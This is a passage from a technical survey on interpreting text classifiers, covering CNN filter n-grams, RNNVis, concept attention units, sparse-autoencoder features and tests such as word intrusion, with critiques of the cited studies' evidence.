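Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) object in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* that accidental n-grams still influence the decision. This is true of the unmodified network, where the 0.92 from the negative filter still adds to the evidence for that class. Accuracy can also stay the same when some predictions become wrong and an equal number become right. Someone explaining a single borderline prediction should therefore keep the low values. For a global explanation,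 the experiment is good evidence that omitting them does little harm.

### Why real phrases score below the maximum

The position scores make it possible to work out which n-gram would activate a filter most, whether or not anyone has ever written it. The researcher takes the highest-scoring word in the vocabulary for each position and puts these words together. Jacovi and colleagues compared these constructed n-grams with the best ones in the electronics reviews:

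| Best n-gram in the reviews | Score | Best word for each position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| poorly designed junk | 7.31 | poorly, displaying, landfill | 10.28 |
| still working perfect | 6.42 | saves, delight, invaluable | 9.00 |
| a mediocre product | 6.91 | began, mediocre, product | 8.42 |

On average, a filter's best real n-gram scored 30% below its best possible one. In almost every case, at least one word in the real n-gram had a low position score. In "poorly designed junk", for example, "poorly" contributes 5.47 of the total score of 7.31.

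Many of the highest-scoring words hardly ever contribute to a high activation. For the "still working perfect" filter, "crt" (a type of screen) has one of the highest scores for the first position, and "england" has one of the highest for the third, but neither appears in the filter's top n-grams. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that if "crt" rarely appears in front of other high-scoring words, the pooling step rarely selects n-grams containing it, so training does not correct its score, which is then essentially random. A word list based on the weights would include "crt" and "england". Counting the n-grams selected in a corpus would mostly leave them out, which is a strong argument for building word lists that way.

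An attacker might also exploit this gap by inserting a few odd word sequences into a review to push filter activations far beyond their usual range and change the prediction. Jacovi and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

They considered two explanations for the low position scores in real n-grams. A filter might respond to several kinds of phrase, each relying on different positions. Or a position might rule out certain words, so that any other word there is good enough.

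### Several patterns in one filter

To test the first explanation, Jacovi and colleagues took all the n-grams that passed a filter's threshold and grouped them by their position scores, treating each three-word n-gram as a point with three coordinates. They used mean shift clustering, which finds regions where the points are dense and does not require choosing the number of groups in advance.

The n-grams for one filter from the Yelp network split into two groups, with 83% and 17% of the n-grams. The larger group contains phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", in which a filler word comes before an intensifier and a positive word. The average scores for its three word positions are 0.75, 1.97 and 2.79. The smaller group contains "go wrong bringing", "go wrong pairing" and "go wrong when". Its averages are 2.87, 2.17 and 0.12, so the third word hardly matters.

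The positive filter responds to "go wrong" because Yelp reviewers mostly use the phrase in "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". It would presumably respond just as strongly to "things go wrong when the manager is away".

The average scores add up to 5.51 for the larger group and 5.16 for the smaller one. The output layer receives only the total, so it can't distinguish an enthusiastic adjective from "go wrong". Someone reading the filter's word list would see "worth", "super" and "wrong" together and might take "wrong" for noise. Grouping the n-grams by their position scores shows that "wrong" belongs to a separate pattern.

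This example shows that a filter can combine unrelated patterns. Jacovi and colleagues write that filters often do so, but they don't report how many of their filters split into several groups. The method could miss some mixtures, because it would put two unrelated kinds of phrase in the same group if they rely on the same positions.

### Negative n-grams

The second explanation was that some positions rule words out. To find such cases, Jacovi and colleagues started from a filter's top n-grams and searched for n-grams that differ in one word but fall below the threshold. They call these negative n-grams. For one filter in an electronics network, "is surprisingly good" was among the highest-scoring n-grams:

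| N-gram | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is probably good | 2.30 | −1.66 | 2.80 | 3.44 |
| is no good | 2.30 | −1.88 | 2.80 | 3.22 |
| is only good | 2.30 | −2.82 | 2.80 | 2.28 |
| is not good | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |

Replacing "surprisingly" with "not" lowers the score by 7.72. Of this drop, 4.32 comes from losing "surprisingly" and 3.40 from the negative score of "not". A word with a score of zero in that position would leave a total of 5.10.

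An n-gram can fall below the threshold because it lost a high-scoring word, which reveals little about the filter. Jacovi and colleagues therefore single out the cases where a word suppresses the activation. They leave out the negative position score and check whether the rest of the n-gram would pass the threshold. If it would, the negative word keeps the n-gram below the threshold. "Is not good" scores 1.70 in full and 5.10 without its negative score, so it is one of these cases if the filter's threshold is between those values.

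A table of selected n-grams can't show this because it leaves out the n-grams that scored lower. "Not" would probably be missing from this filter's row even though it strongly affects the activation. A researcher can recover the missing words from a convolutional filter's position scores, but negation causes wider problems for word counts.

### A fuller description of each filter

Jacovi and colleagues propose replacing the usual list of top n-grams with a more detailed summary of each filter. The summary gives the class the filter supports, the filter's threshold, the purity at that threshold, and the share of selected n-grams that pass it. For each group of n-grams, it then lists the top few examples, each with its total score, position scores and lowest-scoring negative n-grams.

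A reader would see that the Yelp filter supports the positive class and that "was super intriguing" and "go wrong bringing" belong to different patterns. The reader could skip the film-review filter that lost 99.99% of its values, after seeing that almost nothing passes its threshold.

The summary is much longer than a word cloud. With 50 filters, two groups per filter and five examples per group, a reader would have to look through 500 n-grams, not counting the negative ones. Jacovi and colleagues did not test whether the summary helps people understand a classifier.

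### From filters to one ranking of words

A reader who finds this too much may prefer a single ranking of words for the whole model. Marzban and Crick (2020), in *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data*, proposed one that adds up every filter's response to a word. In slightly different notation, their formula is

$$\text{importance}(w) = \sum_{f}\sum_{s}\sum_{i} \left| w_i \, F_{fsi} \right|,$$

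where $w_i$ is entry $i$ of the word's embedding and $F_{fsi}$ is the matching weight of filter $f$ at position $s$. The formula needs only the embeddings and the filter weights, so it takes no account of which n-grams occur in the corpus.

They describe the result as the sum of the activations that a word causes in all filters, but the absolute value is in the wrong place for that. A filter's actual response adds up positive and negative products, which can cancel. If a word's embedding is (3, 3) and the filter's weights are (1, −1), the response is 0, but the formula gives 6. And since $|w_i F_{fsi}| = |w_i|\,|F_{fsi}|$, it simplifies to

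$$\text{importance}(w) = \sum_i c_i\,|w_i|, \qquad c_i = \sum_{f}\sum_{s} |F_{fsi}|.$$

The numbers $c_i$ are the same for every word, so the ranking orders words by the size of their embeddings, with some dimensions counting more than others. The filters affect the ranking only through the network's 100 values of $c_i$.

The ranking was tested on 50,000 IMDb film reviews, with 90% used for training and the rest for testing. Removing stop words, numbers and words not found in an English dictionary left a vocabulary of 23,363 words. The network had 32 filters in its first convolutional layer and 16 in its second, all five words wide. After the vocabulary was ranked, all but the top words were deleted from the reviews, and new networks were trained from scratch on what was left.

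The network with the full vocabulary reached an accuracy of 83.2%. With the top 10% of words, a new network reached 83.7%, and with the top 5% it reached 82.5%. Accuracy fell to 78.2% with 234 words and to 74.6% with 117. In a further comparison, they also let training adjust the embeddings:

| Words kept | Vocabulary size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23,363 | 85.3% |
| Highest-ranked 5% | 1,169 | 84.4% |
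| Random 5% | 1,169 | 64.3% |
| All except the highest-ranked 5% | 22,194 | 74.5% |

Training on the highest-ranked words also took less than half as long, at 36 seconds per pass through the data instead of 82.

The ranking finds useful words, but that does not prove that it explains the original network. The new networks learn from scratch, so the test measures whether the words contain enough information to judge a review. The original network may have relied on other words. Without the top 5% of words, a new network could still classify about three quarters of the reviews correctly.

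Random selection is also a weak comparison. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, so a random 5% leaves very little text in each review. Frequent words often have unusually long embeddings, so a ranking by size would probably favour them. The 1,169 most frequent words would be a better comparison and might do nearly as well.

Their follow-up, *Deep NLP Explainer* (Marzban and Crick, 2021), adds to this suspicion. It compares the filter-based ranking with one based on how much a transformer's prediction changes, on average, when a word is added. The top words of the filter-based ranking appeared in more documents. On IMDb, new networks trained on the top-ranked words did equally well with either ranking, and came close to full-vocabulary performance with only 2% of the words. On Stack Overflow programming questions, which had to be sorted into 20 topics, networks using the top 0.5% of words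 in the filter-based ranking, or about 140 words, slightly outperformed those using the full vocabulary. But neither paper includes a ranking by frequency alone. And since two such different rankings perform equally well on IMDb, retraining can't establish which of them better describes a given classifier.

Adding up the filters also hides where in an n-gram a word has its effect, though this position may not matter much for accuracy. When Marzban and Crick shuffled the weights within each first-layer filter, froze them and retrained the rest of the network, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, compared with 15.3 points for random weights. However, they had already removed stop words, which probably makes word order less important, and the later layers could adapt to the shuffled filters.

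### What class weights add

A sum of absolute responses shows that a word affects the filters but not which class it supports, so "perfect" and "junk" can appear side by side near the top. It also counts all filters equally, including one whose activations hardly ever affect the prediction. In the "fits perfectly" example, the positive filter's 4.12 and the negative filter's 0.92 add up to 5.04, but if the two filters had class weights of equal size and opposite sign, their net effect would be proportional to 3.20.

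In the network of Marzban and Crick, class weights could not have solved this directly, because another convolutional layer and a dense layer of 128 units separate the first filters from the output. In a simpler network, the solution is to multiply each response by its class weight before adding. Yuan, Wu and Xiang, in *Task-specific Word Identification from Short Texts Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, did this with 100 filters that are each one word wide. The score of word $x$ for class $k$ is

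$$s_k(x) = \sum_j W_{kj}\, v_j(x),$$

where $v_j(x)$ is filter $j$'s response to the word. Since each filter covers only one word, a word gets the same score in every text. The scores therefore form a global table with a row per class, although Yuan and colleagues used them to pick out words in individual texts.

They tried both max-pooling and average pooling, which takes the mean of a filter's responses to all the words. With average pooling, the class score is exactly the mean of the word scores, apart from any constant. This isn't true of max-pooling, because the word scores include responses that the pooling step discarded. This may be one reason why average pooling gave better word lists even though it made the classifier slightly less accurate. On short film reviews, the top-scoring word was in a dictionary of sentiment words 66.8% of the time with average pooling and 61.0% with max-pooling,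 while the classifiers' accuracies were 76.9% and 78.3% respectively. A simpler classifier based on TF-IDF picked a dictionary word 43.9% of the time. But matching the dictionary only shows that the words look right to people. If a classifier relied on actors' names, a list that accurately showed this would score badly.

Listing words separately for each class can reveal differences that a combined ranking would hide. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real positive reviews of Chicago hotels from fake positive reviews that people were paid to write. The words it associated with real reviews included "floor", "bathroom", "street" and "parking", while those for fake reviews included "amazing", "luxury" and "recommend". In a combined list, these words would look like an ordinary description of a hotel, but the separate lists suggest that the classifier associates concrete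 details with real reviews and praise with fake ones.

Ranking n-grams using the class weights for only one class can still be misleading, because softmax depends on the differences between class scores. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze therefore subtract an n-gram's average contribution to the other classes from its contribution to the class in question. In the text "great pocket pc phone combination", "great" contributed slightly more to the positive class than "great pocket pc" did (0.082 against 0.079). But "great pocket pc" lowered the negative score more, so it ranks higher after the subtraction (0.192 against 0.179). Several filters often select the same n-gram, so they also add up those filters' contributions.

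Another way to include the class weights is to run the whole network on one word at a time. Shakeel (2020), in *Local vs. Global Interpretations for NLP*, did this with a convolutional network trained on IMDB reviews, placing each word at every possible position in an otherwise empty text. The result is a global explanation with one score per word. Shakeel argues that these scores are a good substitute for deleting each word from real texts and measuring the change. Shakeel also compares them with LIME, which explains a prediction by removing words from the text and fitting a simple model to the results. Shakeel describes the study as work in progress that needs further tests.

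The method works with any number of layers and accounts for the direction of each effect, but it tests words without their context. In a network like that of Jacovi and colleagues, with zeros in the empty positions, a filter's activation for a single word is its highest position score, or zero if all the scores are negative. For the filter that responds to "is surprisingly good", the word "not" scores −2.60, −3.40 and −2.49 at the three positions. On its own, "not" therefore produces an activation of zero, the same as a word that has no effect on the filter, even though it lowers the score of "is not good" by 3.40. The formula of Marzban and Crick would instead add at least 8.49 to the importance of "not" for this filter alone, without showing that the word lowers the filter's activation.

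## Recurrent, transformer and sparse-autoencoder units

A convolutional filter gives the sequence "is not good" the same score in every review, but in recurrent networks and transformers, a unit's response to a word depends on the words around it. "Worth" may raise a unit's activation after "well" and lower it after "not", so each entry in the unit-word table has to combine many different responses into one number.

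### Average responses in recurrent networks

RNNVis, the tool that Ming and colleagues built for recurrent networks, starts from the change in the hidden state at each word:

$$\Delta \mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_{t-1}.$$

Suppose a unit starts at 0, drops to −0.5 at "not" and to −0.7 at "worth", stays there at "the", and ends at −0.6 after "money". The changes are −0.5, −0.2, 0 and +0.1, so "not" accounts for most of the final value.

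The hidden state starts at zero, so the changes add up to the final activations. If the output layer reads the last hidden state, the score of class $k$ therefore splits into one term per word, apart from the constant:

$$\sum_j W_{kj}\,h_{j,T} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_j W_{kj}\,\Delta h_{j,t}.$$

The split is exact, but it attributes everything that happens at a position to the word there. In the example, "worth" gets −0.2 only because "not" came before it.

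The second step averages over these contexts. The expected response of unit $j$ to word $w$ is the mean change over all $n_w$ occurrences of the word in the corpus:

$$s_j(w) = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{t:\,w_t = w}\Delta h_{j,t}.$$

A unit's word list consists of the words with the largest expected responses in absolute value, so it includes both words that raise the activation and words that lower it. For an LSTM, RNNVis uses changes in the cell state, the longer-term memory from which the network computes the hidden state.

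Next, RNNVis builds a graph with units and words as nodes, and connects each unit to each word with a link weighted by the expected response. The graph contains the same information as the unit-word table. A co-clustering algorithm then groups the table's rows and columns at the same time, so that words with similar effects on the same units end up together.

The display draws each group of units as a "memory chip", a rectangle with one small square per unit, and each group of words as a word cloud. Font size depends on how central a word is to its group, not on how strongly the units respond to it. Bands connect the chips to the clouds. A band's width shows the average of all the links between the two groups, and its colour shows the sign. Clicking on a word colours each square by that unit's expected response to the word. The display can handle about 20 groups and 2,000 units.

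Averaging over a group can hide patterns visible in single units. In an LSTM trained to predict the next word, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. If two such units were in the same group, their links to these verbs would largely cancel out, and the band would look thin.

### The Yelp case study

For sentiment analysis, Ming and colleagues used 20,000 Yelp reviews of fewer than 100 words. They counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. They trained a gated recurrent unit network (GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM) with 50 units, which reached 88.6% accuracy on the test set.

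When the researchers asked for two groups, one word cloud contained "love", "awesome" and "helpful", and the other contained "never" and "not". "Bad" and "worst" were missing, even though they occur in the reviews. This made one of the researchers suspicious, and the data turned out to have about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the data by oversampling and retrained the network, its test accuracy was 91.9%, and "rude", "worst" and "bad" appeared in the negative cloud. "Worst" and "excellent" now produced nearly opposite responses across the units.

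The word clouds exposed a real problem, although counting the labels would have exposed it faster. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because copies of the same review could be in both the training and test sets if the oversampling came before the split. Ming and colleagues also showed the two networks to four outside experts, who all guessed correctly which was more accurate, a result that random guessing would produce one time in 16.

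They also compared the network's response to "though" in two sentences that put the same two clauses in opposite orders. One clause praised the food and the other called the staff unhelpful. When the praise came first, "though" moved one group of units much further towards negative sentiment. The network had learned that "though" after praise usually introduces a complaint, and averaging its response to the word over the corpus would mix the two cases.

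### What the average hides

Positive and negative changes cancel in the expected response, just as positive and negative activations cancel in a mean activation. For example, a word that raises a unit's activation by 0.6 in half of its contexts and lowers it by 0.6 in the other half scores zero, so it ranks below a word that always raises the activation by 0.05.

The average also depends on the mix of texts. If the change is +0.6 in positive reviews and −0.6 in negative ones, and the word is equally common in both, the average is zero in a balanced corpus. With three positive reviews for every negative one, the average is 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. The word could move from the bottom of the list to near the top even though the network is the same.

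A word with a consistent meaning can still affect a tanh unit by different amounts, because the unit's activation can't exceed 1. "Excellent" might add 0.6 to a unit at 0.1, but it can add at most 0.1 if earlier praise has already brought the unit to 0.9. Words that usually come late in enthusiastic reviews therefore tend to have smaller average effects.

One remedy is to record the mean size of the changes, ignoring their sign. For the word in the example this would be 0.6, enough to put it on the list. A reader would still need the spread of the changes to see that they go in both directions. RNNVis shows this spread as a band or box plot for individual words and units. Another option is to split the column, for example into "though" after praise and "though" after criticism, but then the researcher has to guess which contexts matter.

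Ming and colleagues also observed that nearly every word changes the activation of nearly every unit, and that each unit can respond strongly to a set of words. They don't give a figure, which would depend on how large a change has to be to count, since a tanh unit's activation hardly ever stays exactly the same. Still, this means that a list of ten words per unit leaves out most of the responses in the table. Rethmeier and colleagues applied a rule to an LSTM that credits each word to a single unit, which produces tidier lists partly by discarding these shared responses.

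### Attention units designed to hold one concept each

Instead of explaining units that mix many things, researchers can build a classifier with units that are meant to be easier to describe. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, placed ten attention units between a text encoder such as BERT and the output layers. Each unit $j$ has a learned vector $\mathbf{g}_j$, which it compares with the encoder's vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ for every word:

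$$\alpha_{j,t} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{g}_j \cdot \mathbf{h}_t)}{\sum_{\tau}\exp(\mathbf{g}_j \cdot \mathbf{h}_\tau)}.$$

The weights $\alpha_{j,t}$ of one unit add up to 1 over a document. A second attention step gives each unit a weight $\beta_j$ for the document as a whole, so the total weight of the word at position $t$ is

$$a_t = \sum_j \beta_j\,\alpha_{j,t}.$$

Two additions to the training push the units towards separate concepts. One is a penalty that is zero only if each unit puts all its weight on a single word that no other unit uses. The other is dropout, which switches off units at random, at a rate of 2% in the networks being explained. Without dropout, one unit took 82% of the weight for sports articles, and the word lists were less coherent.

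To get a word's score for class $k$, Shi and colleagues add up the weight it receives in all training documents that the model assigns to that class. They then divide by the number of times the word occurs in the training corpus, plus a constant $\gamma$:

$$\text{score}_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_w + \gamma}\sum_{d\,\text{ predicted as }\,k}\;\;\sum_{t:\,w_t = w} a_t.$$

They use the predicted class rather than the true one because they want to explain the model. A unit's own word list comes from the same formula, with $\alpha_{j,t}$ in place of $a_t$.

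The score they call a probability is actually a smoothed average of the weight per occurrence, calculated by adding $\gamma$ imaginary occurrences with zero weight. In one test they set $\gamma$ to 1,000, which strongly favours common words. A word that occurs 10 times, always in documents of the class and with a weight of 0.5 each time, scores 5/1,010, or 0.005. A word that occurs 2,000 times with a weight of 0.1 each time scores 200/3,000, or 0.067.

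On 50,000 news articles in five categories, the BERT version with ten units was 92.1% accurate, compared with 92.3% for a version with ordinary attention. For articles classified as business, one unit's list began "inc, corp, massachusetts, boston", another's began "economist, executive, spokesman", and a third unit's list contained mostly cities. "Boston" ranked highly because many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. For film reviews, the numbers 8, 7 and 9 were among the top positive words because reviewers often state their rating.

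These findings about the data are useful, but the units don't each represent a single concept in a strict sense. Shi and colleagues compute the word lists separately for each predicted class, and some units' lists change topic between classes. The unit whose list contains "economist" and "executive" for business articles has "coach" and "manager" for sports articles, so it plausibly represents occupations. But another unit's list changes topic from "economy, retailer, company" in business to "quarterback, player, striker" in sports.

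Shi and colleagues also consider three of the ten units meaningless because their word lists are mostly punctuation and word fragments. They conclude that these units have the least influence, but one of them had slightly more weight for business articles than the occupations unit (0.056 against 0.054), and it may not be meaningless either. The vector BERT produces for a comma also contains information from the rest of the text, so a unit that attends to commas may pass on information that its word list doesn't show.

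To check the word scores, Shi and colleagues built a naive Bayes classifier that multiplies the scores of the five most attended words in a document. It agreed with the original model on about 85% of test documents. The original model was wrong on about 5% of the documents where the two agreed and 16% to 22% of those where they disagreed. The scores therefore carry a lot of information about the class. But any two reasonably accurate classifiers will agree on most documents, and Shi and colleagues did not try the same test with words chosen another way, such as by TF-IDF.

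### Tokens and layers in transformers

One of the business lists includes "##maker". The two hash signs mark a fragment that continues a word, so it presumably comes from words like "drugmaker". If the researcher joined the fragments before counting, each of these words would have its own column with only a few occurrences, and the pattern would be harder to see. But lists with fragments such as "##tem" and "##sp" are of no use to a reader. A good compromise is to keep the fragments in the table and display the whole words they came from.

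Word fragments make up a large share of what some transformer layers respond to. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* looked for features in GPT-2 Small that respond almost exclusively to one token. A feature qualified if its next-highest activation was at most 70% of its highest and at least 60% of its top 20 activations were on the same token. Across all 12 layers, 4,227 features qualified. Only 364 remained when the token also had to begin with a space, which excludes fragments from the middle or end of a word.

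Of these 364 features, 91% were in the first layer. This fits the transformer architecture, because a token's vector in that layer contains little information from other tokens, so a feature there can hardly respond to anything but the token itself. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues describes a similar pattern in earlier studies, with units in lower layers capturing words and their forms and units in higher layers capturing relations across longer stretches of text.

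This is limited evidence that one-word lists fit early layers better. Even in GPT-2's first layer, only 1.35% of the features met the conditions. In Google's Gemma models, such features were spread over the first five layers. With eight different sparse autoencoders for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, just under 1% of the features qualified, so the result also depends on the autoencoder. All of these models predict the next token rather than classify documents.

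Training a transformer to classify can also change where it stores information about words. Sajjad and colleagues report that after fine-tuning, the units that capture linguistic properties were mainly in the lower layers of RoBERTa and XLNet but remained in the higher layers of BERT. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare BERT before and after fine-tuning. On data about Spotify, the sixth layer's features came to respond to a mix of sentiment words and words such as "music" and "app".

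A list can therefore be informative in a late layer too, but it has to be read differently. A listed word more or less causes the activation in the first layer, whereas a unit in a classifier's last layer may respond to a whole document about music, with "music" and "app" listed because such documents tend to contain them.

### Sparse-autoencoder features at each token

A sparse autoencoder computes its features $\mathbf{z}$ from a layer's activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and then tries to reconstruct $\mathbf{h}$ from them:

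$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one recognisable thing.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a BERT classifier that labels news articles as world, sports, business, or science and technology. The autoencoder turns each token's 768 activations into 6,144 features, of which 8 are active. Their tool, SAEfarer, shows the tokens that activate a feature most, each with a few words of context. One feature responds to mentions of two Nintendo game systems and another to discussions of hostages.

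Readers often need to see the activating words in context to understand a feature. For example, one feature responds to the first number in the score of a match. Its word list would contain only numbers, so a reader could not guess that the feature relates to sport.

Strong activations were much easier to interpret than weak ones. One feature activated most strongly on words such as "bombs" and "weapons" in passages about nuclear arms, and more weakly on words such as "troops", "attack" and "threat" in articles about other conflicts. A feature for the Space Shuttle also activated weakly on "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. One reason may be that TopK always keeps eight features, even if fewer fit the token, just as max-pooling always selects an n-gram. A unit-word table that counts every activation above zero would mix strong and weak activations, so a higher threshold or a score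 based on activation strength would be better.

SAEfarer also ranks the features by how they relate to the classifier's predictions. For example, a user can look for features whose activating articles are often technology articles that the classifier mislabels as business. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that such a feature correlates with the error but may not cause it.

Five PhD students who work on interpretability each had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier with the tool. They found the rankings helpful, but some encountered features they could not interpret or whose behaviour was hard to reproduce. If a user copies a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature can respond differently because the rest of the article is missing. Sparse-autoencoder features thus depend on context, like the units they come from.

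Adding up a feature's activations over all tokens, as *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) does, gives one activation per document. Each token contributes its own activation to the total, so assigning credit to positions requires no separate relevance method. However, longer documents tend to have larger totals. To reduce the number of features, *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) gives each one a distribution over words and then merges them into a smaller set of topics.

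### Sparse-autoencoder features for whole documents

In a more extensive study, *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) examined seven language models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on four tasks: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. They took one vector per text from near the end of the network, at the classification token for BERT and at the token just before the answer for GPT-style models.

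ClassifSAE changes the training of the autoencoder in two ways. A simple classifier learns to reproduce the model's predictions from only 20 of the features, which pushes information about the classes into those 20. A penalty also discourages any feature from being active on more than 10% of the texts. After training, the method keeps the 20 features and sets the rest to zero.

Each feature's word cloud is made by joining the 500 texts that activate it most into one document and scoring the words by TF-IDF. GPT-4 then reads the top 20 texts and suggests two keywords. Two features of a news classifier were labelled "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam", which are narrower than the model's category of science and technology. The 10% limit makes such narrow features likely, because each of the four categories contains 25% of the articles, so a feature for a whole category would be penalized.

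Le Bail and colleagues evaluated the features without using the word clouds. They measured how often the model's prediction stays the same when the reconstruction replaces the original vector, and how often removing a feature changes the prediction on texts where that feature is active. They measured a feature's coherence as the average similarity between the texts that activate it, according to a separate language model. On their scale, 0 is the average similarity of two texts from the same dataset.

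They compared ClassifSAE with several other methods. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a standard statistical technique for separating mixed signals, and HI-Concept trains its features specifically to influence the prediction. These are the results for BERT, averaged over the four tasks:

| Method | Prediction kept after reconstruction | Prediction changed by removing a feature | Similarity of activating texts | Texts activating a feature |
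|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39.2% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20.4% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 9.5% |

Of these four methods, ClassifSAE also had the highest similarity score for each of the other six models. It scored between 0.35 and 0.47 across all seven, while the ordinary autoencoder scored between 0.06 and 0.31. HI-Concept's features influenced BERT's predictions more, but the texts that activated them had less in common.

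The averages hide a large difference between tasks. Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE had the highest similarity for every model and task, but in their own results for film reviews, the ordinary autoencoder scored higher for three of the seven models, and all the methods were close to the dataset's average. Two enthusiastic reviews may be about different films, so a measure of general similarity will probably miss what they share. The word clouds probably have the same problem, since they use all the words of reviews that average 234 words. This way of summarising features seems better suited to topics than to sentiment.

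The study also tested each layer of two of the models. The 20 features generally preserved fewer of the model's predictions in earlier layers. The similarity of the activating texts fluctuated between layers but was generally higher in the upper ones. Late layers are therefore better for features that summarise a whole document, even though lists of single words fit early layers best.

The words that activate a feature can help explain a classification error. In one example, the classifier labeled an article about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news. Two sports features were active, but relevance scores indicated that "AFP", the name of a news agency, had strongly activated a feature for world events, probably because it appears in so many articles of that kind.

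Le Bail and colleagues did not compare the sparse-autoencoder features with the model's raw units, so they can't establish that the features are easier to summarise in words than the units. Their comparison with ICA can't establish this either, because every ICA component counted as active on every text, which puts the components' similarity close to 0 by construction. The best evidence is still Bouchacourt and Brison's finding that sparse-autoencoder features were easier to describe than the original embeddings in a medical search system. The same is probably true of classifiers, since a feature that is active on 10% of texts gives a researcher a limited set of texts to summarise, while a BERT unit has a nonzero value on practically all of them. A direct test would build word lists for the raw units and the features from the same corpus, and measure how well each list predicts activations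 on new texts.

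## Reading a word list as what a unit has learned

Suppose a news classifier has a unit whose word list reads "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad". Many readers would conclude that the classifier has learned to detect conflict in the Middle East and uses this to recognise world news. The conclusion combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | For this unit | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
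| Activation claim | The three names activate the unit | High firing rates for the names in new texts |
| Concept claim | The unit detects Middle East conflict | The unit also fires on texts about such conflict that use other words, and rarely fires on anything else |
| Use claim | The classifier relies on the unit to classify texts about such conflict | Changing the unit's activation changes the predictions for those texts |

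The unit-word table is direct evidence for the claim that certain words activate a unit. The claim still has to be tested on new texts, because some words reach the top of a list by chance. A word may also rank high only because it often appears alongside whatever activates the unit. To check this, a researcher can replace "Baghdad" with "Lisbon" in a few texts and measure the activation again.

The table does not establish that the unit has learned a concept, because the same list could come from a unit that responds only to those three names, to Middle East conflict in general, or to all world news in a year when Iraq dominated the headlines.

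Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, state the concept claim strictly, requiring the unit to activate on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. They test the use claim separately, because a network can encode a concept without using it. They applied both tests to units in GPT-2 XL, using 300 descriptions that a language model had written and that had scored well on an easier test. On average, the units activated on 64% of the texts that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the texts that activated them fitted the descriptions. They found no evidence that the units played the causal role that the descriptions implied.

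### Checking that people see a theme

People can name the concept behind a word list only if the list has a recognisable theme. But they are good at finding themes even in words that have little in common, so a researcher's impression that a list has a theme is weak evidence that it does.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test for this called word intrusion and applied it to topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a ranking of words. The test takes a topic's five most probable words and adds a sixth that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it doesn't stand out just for being rare. Eight paid workers see the six words in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong. The topic's score is the share who pick the added word, about 17% if they guess.

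Most people can easily spot "apple" as the word that doesn't belong among "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow". One topic from *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". When workers had to find a word that had been added to this list, seven of the eight picked "taxis", which belonged to the topic. A researcher naming this topic might well have called it "legislation" and overlooked "taxis".

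Chang and colleagues fitted three types of topic model to 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The models that best predicted the words of unseen documents tended to have topics that made less sense to people. So a classifier's high accuracy is no reason to expect clear word lists from its units.

The test can easily be applied to units by taking the sixth word from another unit's list. Names are one difficulty. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns because early trials had required too much general knowledge, but names may be just what a reader of a classifier's lists needs to notice. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a unit can score low without responding at random. The Yelp filter that responds to both "well worth" and "go wrong" would probably score low because its words come from two patterns.

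Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used excerpts of text instead of single words, since many sparse-autoencoder features respond to several tokens in a row. Each question consisted of four 32-token excerpts that activate a feature and one that does not, with some tokens highlighted in each. They took the test themselves for 56 features from a small language model and identified the non-activating excerpt 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was 78% when the activating excerpts came from the strongest tenth of the activations. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

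Nobody has to name the pattern in this version, so a feature can't fail just because its name is bad. This version also comes closer to testing the concept claim, because the test-taker has to judge excerpts that aren't on any list. But the odd excerpt out is usually about something quite different, so a rough idea of the feature is often enough to spot it. The list "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad" would easily pass the word version, but the reader still wouldn't know whether the unit detects conflict or world news.

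### Testing names on new sentences

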